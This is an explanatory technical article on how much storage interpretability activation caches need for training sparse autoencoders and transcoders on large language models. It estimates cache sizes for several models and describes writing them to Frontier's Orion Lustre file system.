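# Storing petabyte-scale model activation datasets on supercomputer parallel file systems

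## What model activations are and why researchers save them

An activation is the vector of numbers that a language model computes for one token of text (a word or part of a word) at one point inside its network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, record activations in bulk and train a second, much simpler network on them to find the concepts the model represents. This method, called dictionary learning, needs activations for billions of tokens, and these take up far more space than the text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports saving about 20 pebibytes of activations for a suite of these simpler networks that Google DeepMind released publicly, even though the largest model studied had only 27 billion parameters. Few academic groups own that much disk storage, but national supercomputer centres do.

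### Tokens, layers and sites

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting vector for each integer and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, so each token has a single running vector, called the residual stream, that continues through all the layers. Lieberum and colleagues describe the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones, and note that any one attention or MLP output is typically a small fraction of it.

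The model width, d, is the number of values in a residual-stream vector. A site is a place in the model where researchers record activations, such as the residual stream after layer 40. Lieberum and colleagues used three sites per layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP adds its output. Their 9-billion-parameter model has 42 layers, which gives 126 sites. Many projects record far fewer. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic recorded only the residual stream halfway through the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose it partly because it is smaller than the MLP's internal layer, so training on it takes less compute, and partly because they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts.

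Activations take up far more storage than the tokens they are computed from. A token is an integer, which fits in two bytes if the vocabulary has at most 65,536 entries and needs three or four if it is larger. In a model 7,168 values wide, a realistic width for one with hundreds of billions of parameters, one activation at one site takes up 14,336 bytes at two bytes per value. That is 7,168 times the size of a two-byte token, and each additional site adds about the same number of bytes.

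### What a sparse autoencoder does with them

The simpler network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Suppose the activation x has 7,168 values and the dictionary size M is about a million. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset, which yields one score for each dictionary entry. A threshold function σ then sets nearly all of the scores to zero, and what is left is the sparse code f(x):

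$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Every entry also has a direction, itself a vector of 7,168 values. The decoder scales the directions of the surviving entries by their scores and adds them up to get an approximation of the original activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

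The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second counts the non-zero scores, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the network could reconstruct x very well by combining small amounts of every entry, and no single entry would need to be meaningful.

Lieberum and colleagues used this loss, with a separate learned threshold for each entry. Other versions keep only the K highest scores, or penalise the sum of the scores instead of the number of nonzero scores.

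Researchers hope that each entry will stand for something a person can recognise. In the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million entries, one entry responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token. The decomposition is only approximate. They report that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained.

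### Why billions of activations

A dictionary with a million entries for a model 7,168 values wide has about 15 billion weights, counting encoder and decoder, so training it takes a lot of data. Rare concepts increase the amount needed, because an entry's weights are trained almost entirely on the tokens where it fires. If a concept appears once in ten million tokens, a run over 8 billion tokens contains about 800 examples of it, while a run over 30 million contains three. Templeton and colleagues classed an entry as dead if it never fired across a sample of ten million tokens, and about 65% of their largest dictionary was dead at the end of training. They expected better training procedures to reduce that share, so lack of data is probably not the whole explanation.

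Published training runs vary widely in length. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest dictionaries and 16 billion for those with a million entries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, reports a dictionary of 16 million entries trained on 40 billion tokens. Larger models also tend to need more tokens. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes work by the interpretability company Goodfire on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's engineers write that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model but that one of this size needs billions, because larger models encode more concepts and draw finer distinctions. That is plausible, but it is a practitioners' rule of thumb rather than a measured law. For a first pass, they recorded a single layer over 3 billion tokens.

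### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation through a sparse code, so it needs one vector per token. A transcoder also uses a sparse code, but it is trained to predict the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input, so it needs both vectors for every token. Researchers want transcoders for tracing circuits, the chains of steps by which a model gets from a prompt to an answer, because a transcoder can stand in for part of the model's computation, while an SAE only describes the model's state.

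A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to all of a model's layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines it so that each dictionary entry reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. The loss sums the prediction errors over all layers, so a training step needs the MLP input and output of every layer for the same token. In a model with 60 layers and a width of 7,168, that is 120 vectors, or about 1.7 megabytes per token. Researchers can store data for single-site SAEs in separate files for each site, in any order, but to train a cross-layer transcoder they need a way to bring all of a token's vectors back together.

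McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) state in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to the 2024 suite, that a cross-layer transcoder's input batch grows in proportion to the number of layers in the model, and its parameter count grows with the square of that number. They trained SAEs on models of up to 27 billion parameters but cross-layer transcoders only on the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

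### Why save activations at all

An activation cache is a set of activations saved to storage so that several training runs can read them. The alternative is to run the model, train on each batch of activations as it appears, and then discard the batch. Whether storing or recomputing activations takes fewer resources depends on the machine, but the main reason to save them is that researchers don't know the right value of λ beforehand and need to try several. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs covering about 400 combinations of model, site and dictionary size, or roughly five sparsity levels for each combination. With a cache, the large model runs once and all five training runs read the saved activations. Lieberum and colleagues found it useful to vary sparsity independently of the other settings and to retrain whenever they wished, though they concede that the case for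 saving would be weaker if the exact settings were known in advance. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, rests on the similar reasoning that the work of building a cache once is justified when training uses the same activations several times.

A cache also makes controlled comparisons easier. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same tokens in the same order, changing only the format of the stored activations. When two runs used the same random seed and the same stored bytes, the second reproduced the first exactly, so any difference between runs with the same seed had to come from the storage format.

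Shuffling is a weaker reason to save activations. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have related activations, so a training batch taken straight from the model would contain too many similar ones. Lieberum and colleagues mixed their activations in buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this. At a width of 7,168 and two bytes per value, such a bucket takes about 14 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of one large server, so shuffling this way does not by itself justify petabytes of disk.

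To find out what a dictionary entry meant, Templeton and colleagues looked at the passages that activated it most strongly, which is how the Golden Gate Bridge entry got its name. This requires a link from each activation back to its token. The link is easy to lose because the software that runs large models efficiently merges unrelated documents into one batch and cuts long documents into chunks. Goodfire had to separate the batches again before writing them to disk and tag each record with its document, position and chunk. An SAE would train just as well on untagged vectors, but its users would have to run the model again to find the text behind them.

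### Where the data sits on a supercomputer

A supercomputer is made up of many separate computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 9,856 nodes and ranked third on the November 2026 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Its main storage is Orion, a file system with 679 petabytes of usable space, according to the *Frontier User Guide* from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs both Frontier and Orion.

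The storage closest to a Frontier node's processors is a pair of 1.92-terabyte solid-state drives inside the node, which only that node can use directly. A user requests the drives when submitting a job, copies data in, and copies out anything worth keeping. Together they hold about 268 million activations of 14,336 bytes each, far fewer than the billions that a large run needs.

Orion is a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. It runs the open-source software Lustre. Oak Ridge operates Orion as scratch, meaning fast shared storage for temporary data that is regularly cleared and not backed up. Under the rules in OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*, a file that nobody has read or changed for 90 days becomes eligible for deletion. Data worth keeping longer belongs in Kronos, an archive that stores data on disk and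 copies it to tape. Frontier's compute nodes cannot reach Kronos directly, so users have to move data back to Orion before a training job can read it.

Sizes at this scale come in two units that are easy to confuse. A petabyte (PB) is 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. A pebibyte (PiB) is 2<sup>50</sup> bytes, about 12.6% more, so the 20 PiB Gemma Scope cache is about 22.5 PB. For Orion, slides from the Cray User Group's conference, CUG (2023), list 667.6 PB of hard disk and 11.4 PB of flash for file data, which add up to the official 679 PB. *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems* (Frenza, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) lists 593 PB and 10.1 PB for the same two pools. The disk figure is about 75 PB lower, a difference more than three times the size of the Gemma Scope cache, but Orion probably had not shrunk. Dividing the older figures by 1.126 gives the newer ones, so the later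 slides almost certainly count pebibytes but label them PB.

One petabyte holds about 500 billion pages of text, according to Oak Ridge's storage chief Dustin Leverman, quoted in insideHPC's *Orion* (2023). The same petabyte holds activations from one site of the 7,168-wide model for about 70 billion tokens, or 140 million pages at 500 tokens per page.

Capacity is the number of bytes a system can hold, and bandwidth is the number it can move per second. Moving a petabyte takes 200 seconds at 5 terabytes a second and eleven and a half days at 1 gigabyte a second. Of Frontier's two fast storage layers, the drives inside the nodes have more bandwidth and the Orion file system has more capacity. OLCF puts the drives' combined peak write speed at more than 35 terabytes a second, compared with 5 for Orion, but together they hold only about 38 petabytes, roughly an eighteenth of Orion's capacity.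 A job also cannot use the drives as one pool. If a cache is larger than the 3.84 terabytes in a single node, it must either be split across many nodes for the length of a job or go to Orion, where every project on the machine competes for the same bandwidth.

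## How many bytes a dictionary-learning run produces

The size of an activation cache follows from one multiplication, and the answer can be anything from a few gigabytes to more than Orion holds. Suppose a project stores activations for N tokens, uses b bytes for each value, and records a vector of width w<sub>s</sub> at each site s. The size of the cache in bytes is then

$$B = N \times b \times \sum_{s} w_s$$

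The sum is the model width d for a single residual-stream site and d × L for the residual stream after each of L layers.

The total is easy to estimate from the bytes per token, because one kilobyte per token is one terabyte per billion tokens. Storing one 14,336-byte activation per token takes 14.3 TB per billion tokens, and storing a set of vectors totaling 4 MB per token takes 4 PB.

### Who decides each factor

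N is the number of stored activations. The researchers choose it, usually before they know how many tokens the dictionary will need. A training run can process more than N activations by passing over the same cache several times. N is also slightly smaller than the number of tokens in the text. Lieberum and colleagues, for instance, kept no activations for the markers at the start and end of a document, or for padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length.

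The storage format determines b. A 32-bit number takes four bytes and a 16-bit number takes two. Lieberum and colleagues used 32 bits in all their experiments, but two bytes are enough for many projects. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which compares five kinds of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, cached activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number but much less precision. It kept the dictionary's weights in 32 bits. A model that runs in bfloat16 usually produces its vectors in that format, and writing them in 32 bits only adds sixteen zeros to each value.

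The model's design fixes the widths and the number of layers, so the researchers' only choice here is which sites to record. The residual stream and anything a layer adds to it are d wide. The MLP's internal layer is wider. In Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, it has 53,248 values, compared with a model width of 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Recording it for 8 billion tokens at two bytes per value would take 852 TB per layer.

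Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel, and each head produces a short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end, and a final matrix turns the result into a vector of width d. At the attention site, Lieberum and colleagues recorded the joined vector, before the final matrix mixes the heads' contributions. Its width is the number of heads times the number of values per head, which in some models is more than twice d.

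The formula leaves out a few things, most of them small. A 16-byte label that links each vector to its document and position adds about 0.1% to a 14,336-byte activation. The trained dictionaries also add little. One with a million entries for a 7,168-wide model takes about 60 GB at four bytes per weight. A second copy of the cache, however, doubles the storage required.

### Checking the formula against published caches

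*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) provides the cleanest test of the formula. It describes SAEs trained on two models of gene activity in single cells. For one of them, scGPT, the researchers stored 3,561,832 vectors per layer, each with 512 values at four bytes per value. The formula gives 7.29 GB per layer, and the paper reports about 6.8 GB. Since 7.29 GB is 6.79 gibibytes (2<sup>30</sup> bytes each), the researchers almost certainly counted in gibibytes and wrote GB, the same mistake as in the figures for Orion's capacity.

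*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports that 1.28 billion activations from Llama-3.1 8B, which is 4,096 wide, take up 9.54 TiB in bfloat16. The unit is correct, since 1.28 billion × 4,096 values × 2 bytes is 10.49 TB, or 9.54 TiB.

Figures in Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al., 2024) test the formula at a much larger scale. The paper reports that 8 billion tokens at one site of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 take about 100 TiB. That model is 3,584 wide, so the formula gives 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes = 115 TB, or 104 TiB. The paper reports about 17 PiB for all sites and layers of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models together. This total seems to be based on the rounded 100 TiB figure. At 100 TiB each, the larger model's 126 sites take 12,600 TiB. The smaller model is 2,304 wide, so its 78 sites take about 64 TiB each, which brings the total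 to 17.2 PiB. With exact widths, including attention sites of 4,096 values in the larger model and 2,048 in the smaller, the total is 18.4 PiB, about 8% above the reported figure.

Gemma Scope gives about 20 PiB for the whole project and attributes the difference to longer runs, the 27-billion-parameter model and a generous buffer of extra tokens. Training million-entry dictionaries at six residual-stream sites used 16 billion tokens instead of 8 billion, which adds only 0.5 PiB. Three sites in the 27-billion-parameter model add 0.4 PiB, and three in a chat-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter model add 0.3 PiB. The extra tokens and the inputs for a set of transcoders on the smallest model presumably make up most of the rest.

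For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB, nearly five times as much, although the largest model again had 27 billion parameters. In their announcement, they describe this only as "data", but nearly all of it must have been activations, because the roughly one trillion dictionary parameters they trained would fill only 4 TB at four bytes each.

Most of the growth comes from covering the larger models in full. In the first suite, the 27-billion-parameter model had SAEs on the residual stream at three layers. For the second, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of five models. They also trained a transcoder at every layer, which adds a fourth vector per layer if they stored the MLP's input separately. With four vectors per layer, the five models produce about 2.5 million values per token. Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers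 and a width of 5,376, produces about half of them. The two models that the first suite covered in full produce about 0.65 million values per token.

Every dictionary in the second suite has a counterpart for the chat-tuned version of its model, which needs its own cache because its different weights produce different activations. That cache was probably smaller, because McDougall and colleagues started from the finished dictionaries and only fine-tuned them on chat data. Runs with other dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and random seeds can share a cache, as can the cross-layer transcoders, so they should have added almost no data.

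McDougall and colleagues don't give a token count, but we can guess it from the 110 PB total. At four bytes per value, 2.5 million values per token take up 10 megabytes, so 110 PB corresponds to about 11 billion tokens. That would be consistent with 8 billion tokens for the original models and a few billion more for the chat versions and spares. At two bytes per value, the count would be 22 billion, but four bytes seems more likely because they kept most of the first suite's training method.

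Of the figures here, only Goodfire's comes from a model with more than a few tens of billions of parameters. That model, Kimi K2 Thinking, has activations 7,168 values wide, so 3 billion tokens at one layer take up 43 TB at two bytes per value. Goodfire reports about 33 TB on disk after compression, which is 23% less, or about 12 bits per value instead of 16. If its engineers counted in tebibytes, the reduction is 16%.

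### Estimates for three large models

The tested formula can also be applied to models that few groups have studied in this way. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 128 attention heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the same shape. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast such models can run, lists 128 heads of 128 values for both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so the attention site is 16,384 wide in each.

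The third model, Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and 96 attention heads, according to its model card. With 128 values per head, its attention site is 12,288 values wide.

The table assumes 8 billion tokens and two bytes per value, except where a row says otherwise. Compression is not included.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | Kimi K3 |
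|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Layers × width | 126 × 16,384 | 61 × 7,168 | 93 × 7,168 |
| Width of attention site | 16,384 | 16,384 | 12,288 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 262 TB | 115 TB | 115 TB |
| Residual stream, all layers | 33 PB | 7.0 PB | 10.7 PB |
| – with 1 billion tokens | 4.1 PB | 0.9 PB | 1.3 PB |
| – with 40 billion tokens | 165 PB | 35 PB | 53 PB |
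| – with four-byte values | 66 PB | 14 PB | 21 PB |
| Cross-layer transcoder (MLP input and output, all layers) | 66 PB | 14 PB | 21 PB |
| Three sites per layer, all layers | 99 PB | 30 PB | 40 PB |
| – with four-byte values | 198 PB | 60 PB | 79 PB |

Goodfire's two published projects on models of this size both correspond to the one-layer row. Before Kimi K2 Thinking, the company trained SAEs on DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for any model of that scale. Goodfire released the two dictionaries, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, as *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, and both use activations from layer 37. One layer of R1 takes about as much space per token as one site of Gemma 2 9B did in 2024, because R1 is twice as wide but the Gemma values took four bytes instead of two.

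The all-layers rows are closer to what Google DeepMind did for the Gemma models. Caching three sites in every layer of Llama 3.1 405B would take 99 PB, a little less than the 110 PB stored for Gemma Scope 2 and about 15% of Orion's capacity. With 40 billion tokens, the cache would take 495 PB, nearly three quarters of Orion's capacity. With four-byte values as well, it would take 991 PB, more than Orion's total capacity.

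The cross-layer transcoder row matches the row for the residual stream with four-byte values, because two vectors at two bytes per value take the same space as one vector at four. The transcoder's total is harder to reduce, though, because its layers can't be recorded and deleted in batches. Someone training single-site SAEs can record ten layers, delete them, and then record ten more.

A project that wants both SAEs and a cross-layer transcoder can use the same 66 PB for both if it stores the residual stream after each layer and each MLP's output. In a model like Llama, the residual stream after a layer is the stream before the MLP plus the MLP's output. Researchers can therefore subtract the MLP's output from the stored stream and apply the model's own normalisation to recover the MLP's input, apart from rounding error.

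Where researchers record attention makes a large difference to dataset size for DeepSeek-V3 but hardly any for Llama. In DeepSeek-V3, the joined head outputs are more than twice as wide as the residual stream and account for 16 of the 30 PB in the three-site row. Recording attention after the final matrix instead would reduce the total to 21 PB, but researchers could no longer see what each head contributed.

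### Parameter count is a poor guide

For the same number of tokens, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 4.7 times as much space as that of DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 has about two thirds more parameters. The size depends on the model's width multiplied by its number of layers, and Llama is 2.3 times as wide and has about twice as many layers.

Even among dense models, parameters grow faster than activations. A layer of Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 12 × d² weights, where d is the layer's width, so doubling the width quadruples the layer's weights but only doubles its output values. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but its residual stream has just under 16 times as many values per token across all layers.

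Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the link between parameter count and residual stream size. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 takes in a 7,168-wide vector and returns one of the same width, and the layer adds the chosen experts' outputs together, so developers can add experts without widening the residual stream. By a rough count, 650 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters belong to experts, and each token uses only eight of the 256 selectable experts in a layer, plus one shared by all tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters but the same 61 layers and the same width as DeepSeek-V3, so its residual stream takes the same space per token.

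Across model families, the amount of activation data doesn't follow parameter count. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its residual stream takes up 10.5 PB at 8 billion tokens. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters but produces 10.7 PB. Llama 3.1 405B produces 4.7 times as much residual-stream data as DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. Across all three sites the ratio falls to 3.3, because DeepSeek-V3's attention site is wide.

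The compute needed to run the model over the text is separate from the size of the cache and depends mostly on the number of active parameters.

### Newer models with a wider residual path

In some models released in 2026, the residual stream after layer 40 is no longer a single vector of width d. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and the same depth and width as V3, 61 layers and 7,168. It replaces the ordinary residual stream with hyper-connections, which carry four parallel streams from layer to layer. Each layer takes as input a weighted mix of the four, 7,168 values wide, and adds its output back to all of them in different proportions. The model computes new weights for every token.

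Researchers can therefore record either the mix or all four streams, a choice they didn't have with V3. Recording the mix takes 115 TB per layer at 8 billion tokens, as before. Recording all four streams takes 459 TB per layer, or 28 PB for the whole model, not far below the total for Llama 3.1 405B. The mix contains what the layer works with, but it can omit information that the streams carry past that layer for later use, and researchers can't reconstruct the streams from it afterwards. It would be safer to store all four streams for at least a few layers and test whether dictionaries trained on them learn anything that the mix leaves out.

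Attention data also grows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads that each output 512 values, so their concatenated output has 65,536 values and takes about 1 PB per layer, four times as much as one residual layer of Llama 3.1 405B. The model projects this output in two stages, with a vector of 16,384 values in between. Recording that intermediate vector instead would cut the volume to 262 TB per layer, but the first stage has already mixed the heads within groups.

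Hyper-connections may be spreading. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a smaller, 40-layer model that also uses them. Other developers have changed the residual path without widening it. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, contrasts DeepSeek's approach with Kimi K3's attention residuals, which connect layers through learned weights. The estimates for Kimi K3 therefore assume a single 7,168-wide vector per layer. They probably also hold for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared in November 2026. Raschka finds that it keeps all 93 layers and mainly changes the type of attention in 24 of them.

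### How many tokens a large model needs

Widths and layer counts are in the model's documentation, and using four bytes per value instead of two only doubles the total. The number of tokens, N, is much less certain. The table's 8 billion is the most common budget in Gemma Scope's training runs and lies between Goodfire's 3 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's 40 billion for GPT-4. Nobody has measured how many tokens a good dictionary needs for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Across the table's range of 1 to 40 billion tokens, the storage needed for a single residual layer of Llama 3.1 405B increases from 33 TB to 1.3 PB.

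Dataset sizes vary even more in recent work on smaller models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 5 million tokens for each of five models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. At four bytes per value, the largest model's activations would take up 82 GB. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used 500 million tokens from one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, about 4 TB at two bytes per value. *Beyond Token Scale* used exactly 1 billion tokens, which makes 8 TB. These budgets suited particular experiments, but they don't show how much data a dictionary needs for the harder goal of covering most of what a model represents.

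Published runs also vary widely in the number of tokens they use per dictionary entry. Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries had about 244,000 tokens per entry, and its million-entry ones had about 15,000, the same as in *Beyond Token Scale*. OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 had about 2,500. Some of this decline is probably due to the cost of processing more text as dictionaries grew. If a 16-million-entry dictionary needed 15,000 tokens per entry, it would take about 250 billion tokens, and the activations from a single residual layer of Llama 3.1 405B would fill 8 PB.

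The storage requirement could also be much lower. Koriagin and colleagues replayed a stored set of activations 8 to 64 times smaller than the training budget with little loss of quality, but they tested this only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and dictionaries of up to about 128,000 entries.

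## Writing activations to Frontier's Orion file system

A harvesting job runs a model over a large body of text and saves the activations. The GPUs have to keep running the model at close to full speed while the job continuously writes activations to disk. Goodfire has published a detailed account of how it did this for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's code uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, whereas Frontier has AMD GPUs. AMD offers close equivalents to CUDA's functions, so the design should carry over to Frontier, though it may not run as fast there.

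### From GPU memory to a file

Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a model for many requests at once). A naive approach running at 100 tokens per second would take about a year to process 3 billion tokens. The modified server processed 14,000 tokens per second on an eight-GPU node, so ten nodes could finish in six hours.

Part of that speed comes from not generating text during the harvest. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel in one pass, but it writes new text one token at a time. Goodfire therefore prepared all the texts beforehand, including any that the model itself had written.

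Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for one GPU, so it is split across eight. Each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes a partial result, and the GPUs combine these results at certain points in every layer. Goodfire records the residual stream just after one of those points, once the layer has added its MLP output. Every GPU then has the same complete vector, so the software only has to make sure that one copy is saved. Recording earlier would require collecting and assembling eight fragments of each vector.

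The activation then moves to disk in three steps:

1. The GPU copies it into a staging buffer, a block of GPU memory that the software has set aside in advance. This copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can go straight on to its next layer. The software also adds a small record to a queue, noting where the copy is and which tokens it belongs to.
2. A separate thread on the CPU takes the record from the queue, waits for a signal that the first copy is complete, and moves the data into pinned CPU memory. The operating system can't move pinned memory around, so the GPU can transfer data into it directly and at high speed.
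3. A third thread compresses the data, groups it into larger batches and writes it to disk.

The writer also has to undo SGLang's merging and chunking of documents so that each vector stays linked to its token. Because chunks of one document may arrive in different batches, the writer adds each chunk's starting position in the document to the positions of the tokens within that chunk. Later software can then reassemble the document without any SGLang-specific code.

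These buffers let the model, the GPU-to-CPU link and the disk run at different speeds for a while, but if the disk falls behind for long enough, the buffers fill and the model has to wait. OLCF's notice for a May 2026 training session described file access as a possible "silent bottleneck" for AI work on Frontier.

### How much data arrives each second

A node processing 14,000 tokens per second through a model 7,168 values wide produces about 0.2 GB/s of activations per layer at two bytes per value, which a single good solid-state drive can keep up with. All 61 layers together produce about 12 GB/s, so about 375 such nodes would use all of Orion's peak write speed of 4.6 TB/s. Together they would process 8 billion tokens in 25 minutes.

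Goodfire measured its speed while recording a single layer, and nobody has shown that it holds for 61 layers. The staging buffers would compete with the model for GPU memory, and compression that needs little CPU time at 0.2 GB/s could occupy many cores at 12 GB/s. The link between GPU and CPU is less of a worry. *Frontier* (Atchley, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports measured speeds on a Frontier node of 25.5 GB/s between one CPU core and one GPU device, and about 180 GB/s for all eight devices together. Since every GPU has the complete residual stream, each could save a different eighth of the layers.

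Frontier's nodes are also slower than the 375-node figure assumes. Each node has four AMD GPUs, and each GPU consists of two devices with 64 GB of memory apiece, for a total of 512 GB per node. DeepSeek-V3's weights take 671 GB at one byte per parameter, and Llama 3.1 405B's take 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so either model needs at least two nodes.

A node's computing speed sets a rough upper limit on how fast it can produce activations. Atchley and colleagues measured about 111 trillion 16-bit operations per second on each device, or 890 trillion per node. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per active weight, so a node can process at most about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active weights, and 1,100 for Llama 3.1 405B. If the job records the residual stream after every layer, each node produces at most about 10.5 GB/s of activations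 for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.5 GB/s for Llama.

Real inference runs well below these maximum rates. If 1,000 nodes ran Llama at a third of the maximum, they would write about 1.5 TB/s, a third of Orion's peak, and finish the 33 PB residual-stream cache in about six hours. Orion's speed would limit the job only if it used several thousand nodes or if the file system delivered much less than its peak.

### How Orion is built

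Lustre, the software behind Orion, uses metadata servers to track names, directories and the location of each file's contents, and object storage servers to hold the contents. To write a file, a program first gets the storage location from a metadata server, then sends the data directly to the object storage servers. The metadata servers therefore handle many small requests without having to carry most of the data.

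Orion has 450 storage servers, and each manages three object storage targets (OSTs), one on flash and two on hard disk. *The Orion File System*, by Mohr, Leverman and Hanley, describes their hardware. A disk OST combines 53 drives of 18 TB. For every eleven blocks of data, it stores two blocks of parity, which it uses to rebuild the contents of failed drives. It also keeps two drives' worth of space spare, and about 740 TB is usable. A flash OST holds about 25 TB.

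Each of the 40 metadata servers has its own flash drives, totaling about 240 TB per server. These drives hold file names and locations, as well as the first part of every file.

The table gives the theoretical speeds from OLCF and Atchley and colleagues, and the speeds that Atchley and colleagues measured.

| Tier | Drives | Usable capacity | Peak read / write | Measured read / write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
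| Metadata (flash) | 480 | 9.7 PB | 0.8 / 0.4 TB/s | – |
| Performance (flash) | 5,400 | 11.4 PB | 10 / 10 TB/s | 11.7 / 9.4 TB/s |
| Capacity (hard disk) | 47,700 | 667.6 PB | 5.5 / 4.6 TB/s | 4.9 / 4.3 TB/s |

The capacities come from Mohr and colleagues because the better-known figures are inconsistent. OLCF's documentation gives 679 PB for the disk tier alone, but *Deploying a Parallel File System for the World's First Exascale Supercomputer* (Hanley, Leverman and colleagues) gives that number for the disk and performance tiers together. The 593 PB that Frenza and colleagues listed in April 2026 is almost certainly the disk tier's capacity in pebibytes, labelled PB.

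Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) make the opposite mistake by giving the disk tier's capacity as about 680 PiB. That would be 766 PB, nearly 100 PB more than the tier holds. Anyone planning a cache of tens of petabytes should check the unit before relying on these numbers.

### Peak and measured speeds

The disk tier reached a write speed of 4.3 TB/s in a benchmark that Oak Ridge staff designed to find out what the hardware could do. That is 93% of its theoretical peak, which is very good for a file system of this size.

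*Deep Dive into OLCF Storage Systems* (Brim, 2023) reports tests of scientific applications from before Orion opened to users. WarpX, a plasma simulation, wrote one file per process from 4,096 nodes at about 7.9 TiB/s. GTC, another simulation code, reached about 5.2 TiB/s from 2,048 nodes. Both speeds exceed the disks' peak, although nearly all of the data belonged on disk. Memory in the nodes and servers probably absorbed much of it first. WarpX wrote 1.5 GiB from each of about 32,000 processes, which takes only six seconds at the reported speed. A harvest that runs for hours writes too much data for memory to absorb in this way, so 4.3 TB/s is the more relevant limit.

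In Brim's third test, 512 nodes running the code Flash-X all wrote to a single shared file, and the write speed dropped to 6 GiB/s. Spreading the file across many disk OSTs made writing about 20 times faster, but each node still wrote at less than a tenth of the speed of a node running GTC.

Astrophysicists had the same problem once the machine was in use. *The XMAGNET exascale MHD simulations of SMBH feedback in galaxy groups* (2025) reports that a single output file took more than half an hour to write with the default settings, and that simulations crashed or silently stalled. After much experimentation, the team turned off two features and spread the file over a fixed number of OSTs, which cut the time to about three minutes when the write didn't stall. Activation data doesn't need a shared file, because no process needs to read what another has written, so each process can write its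 own file.

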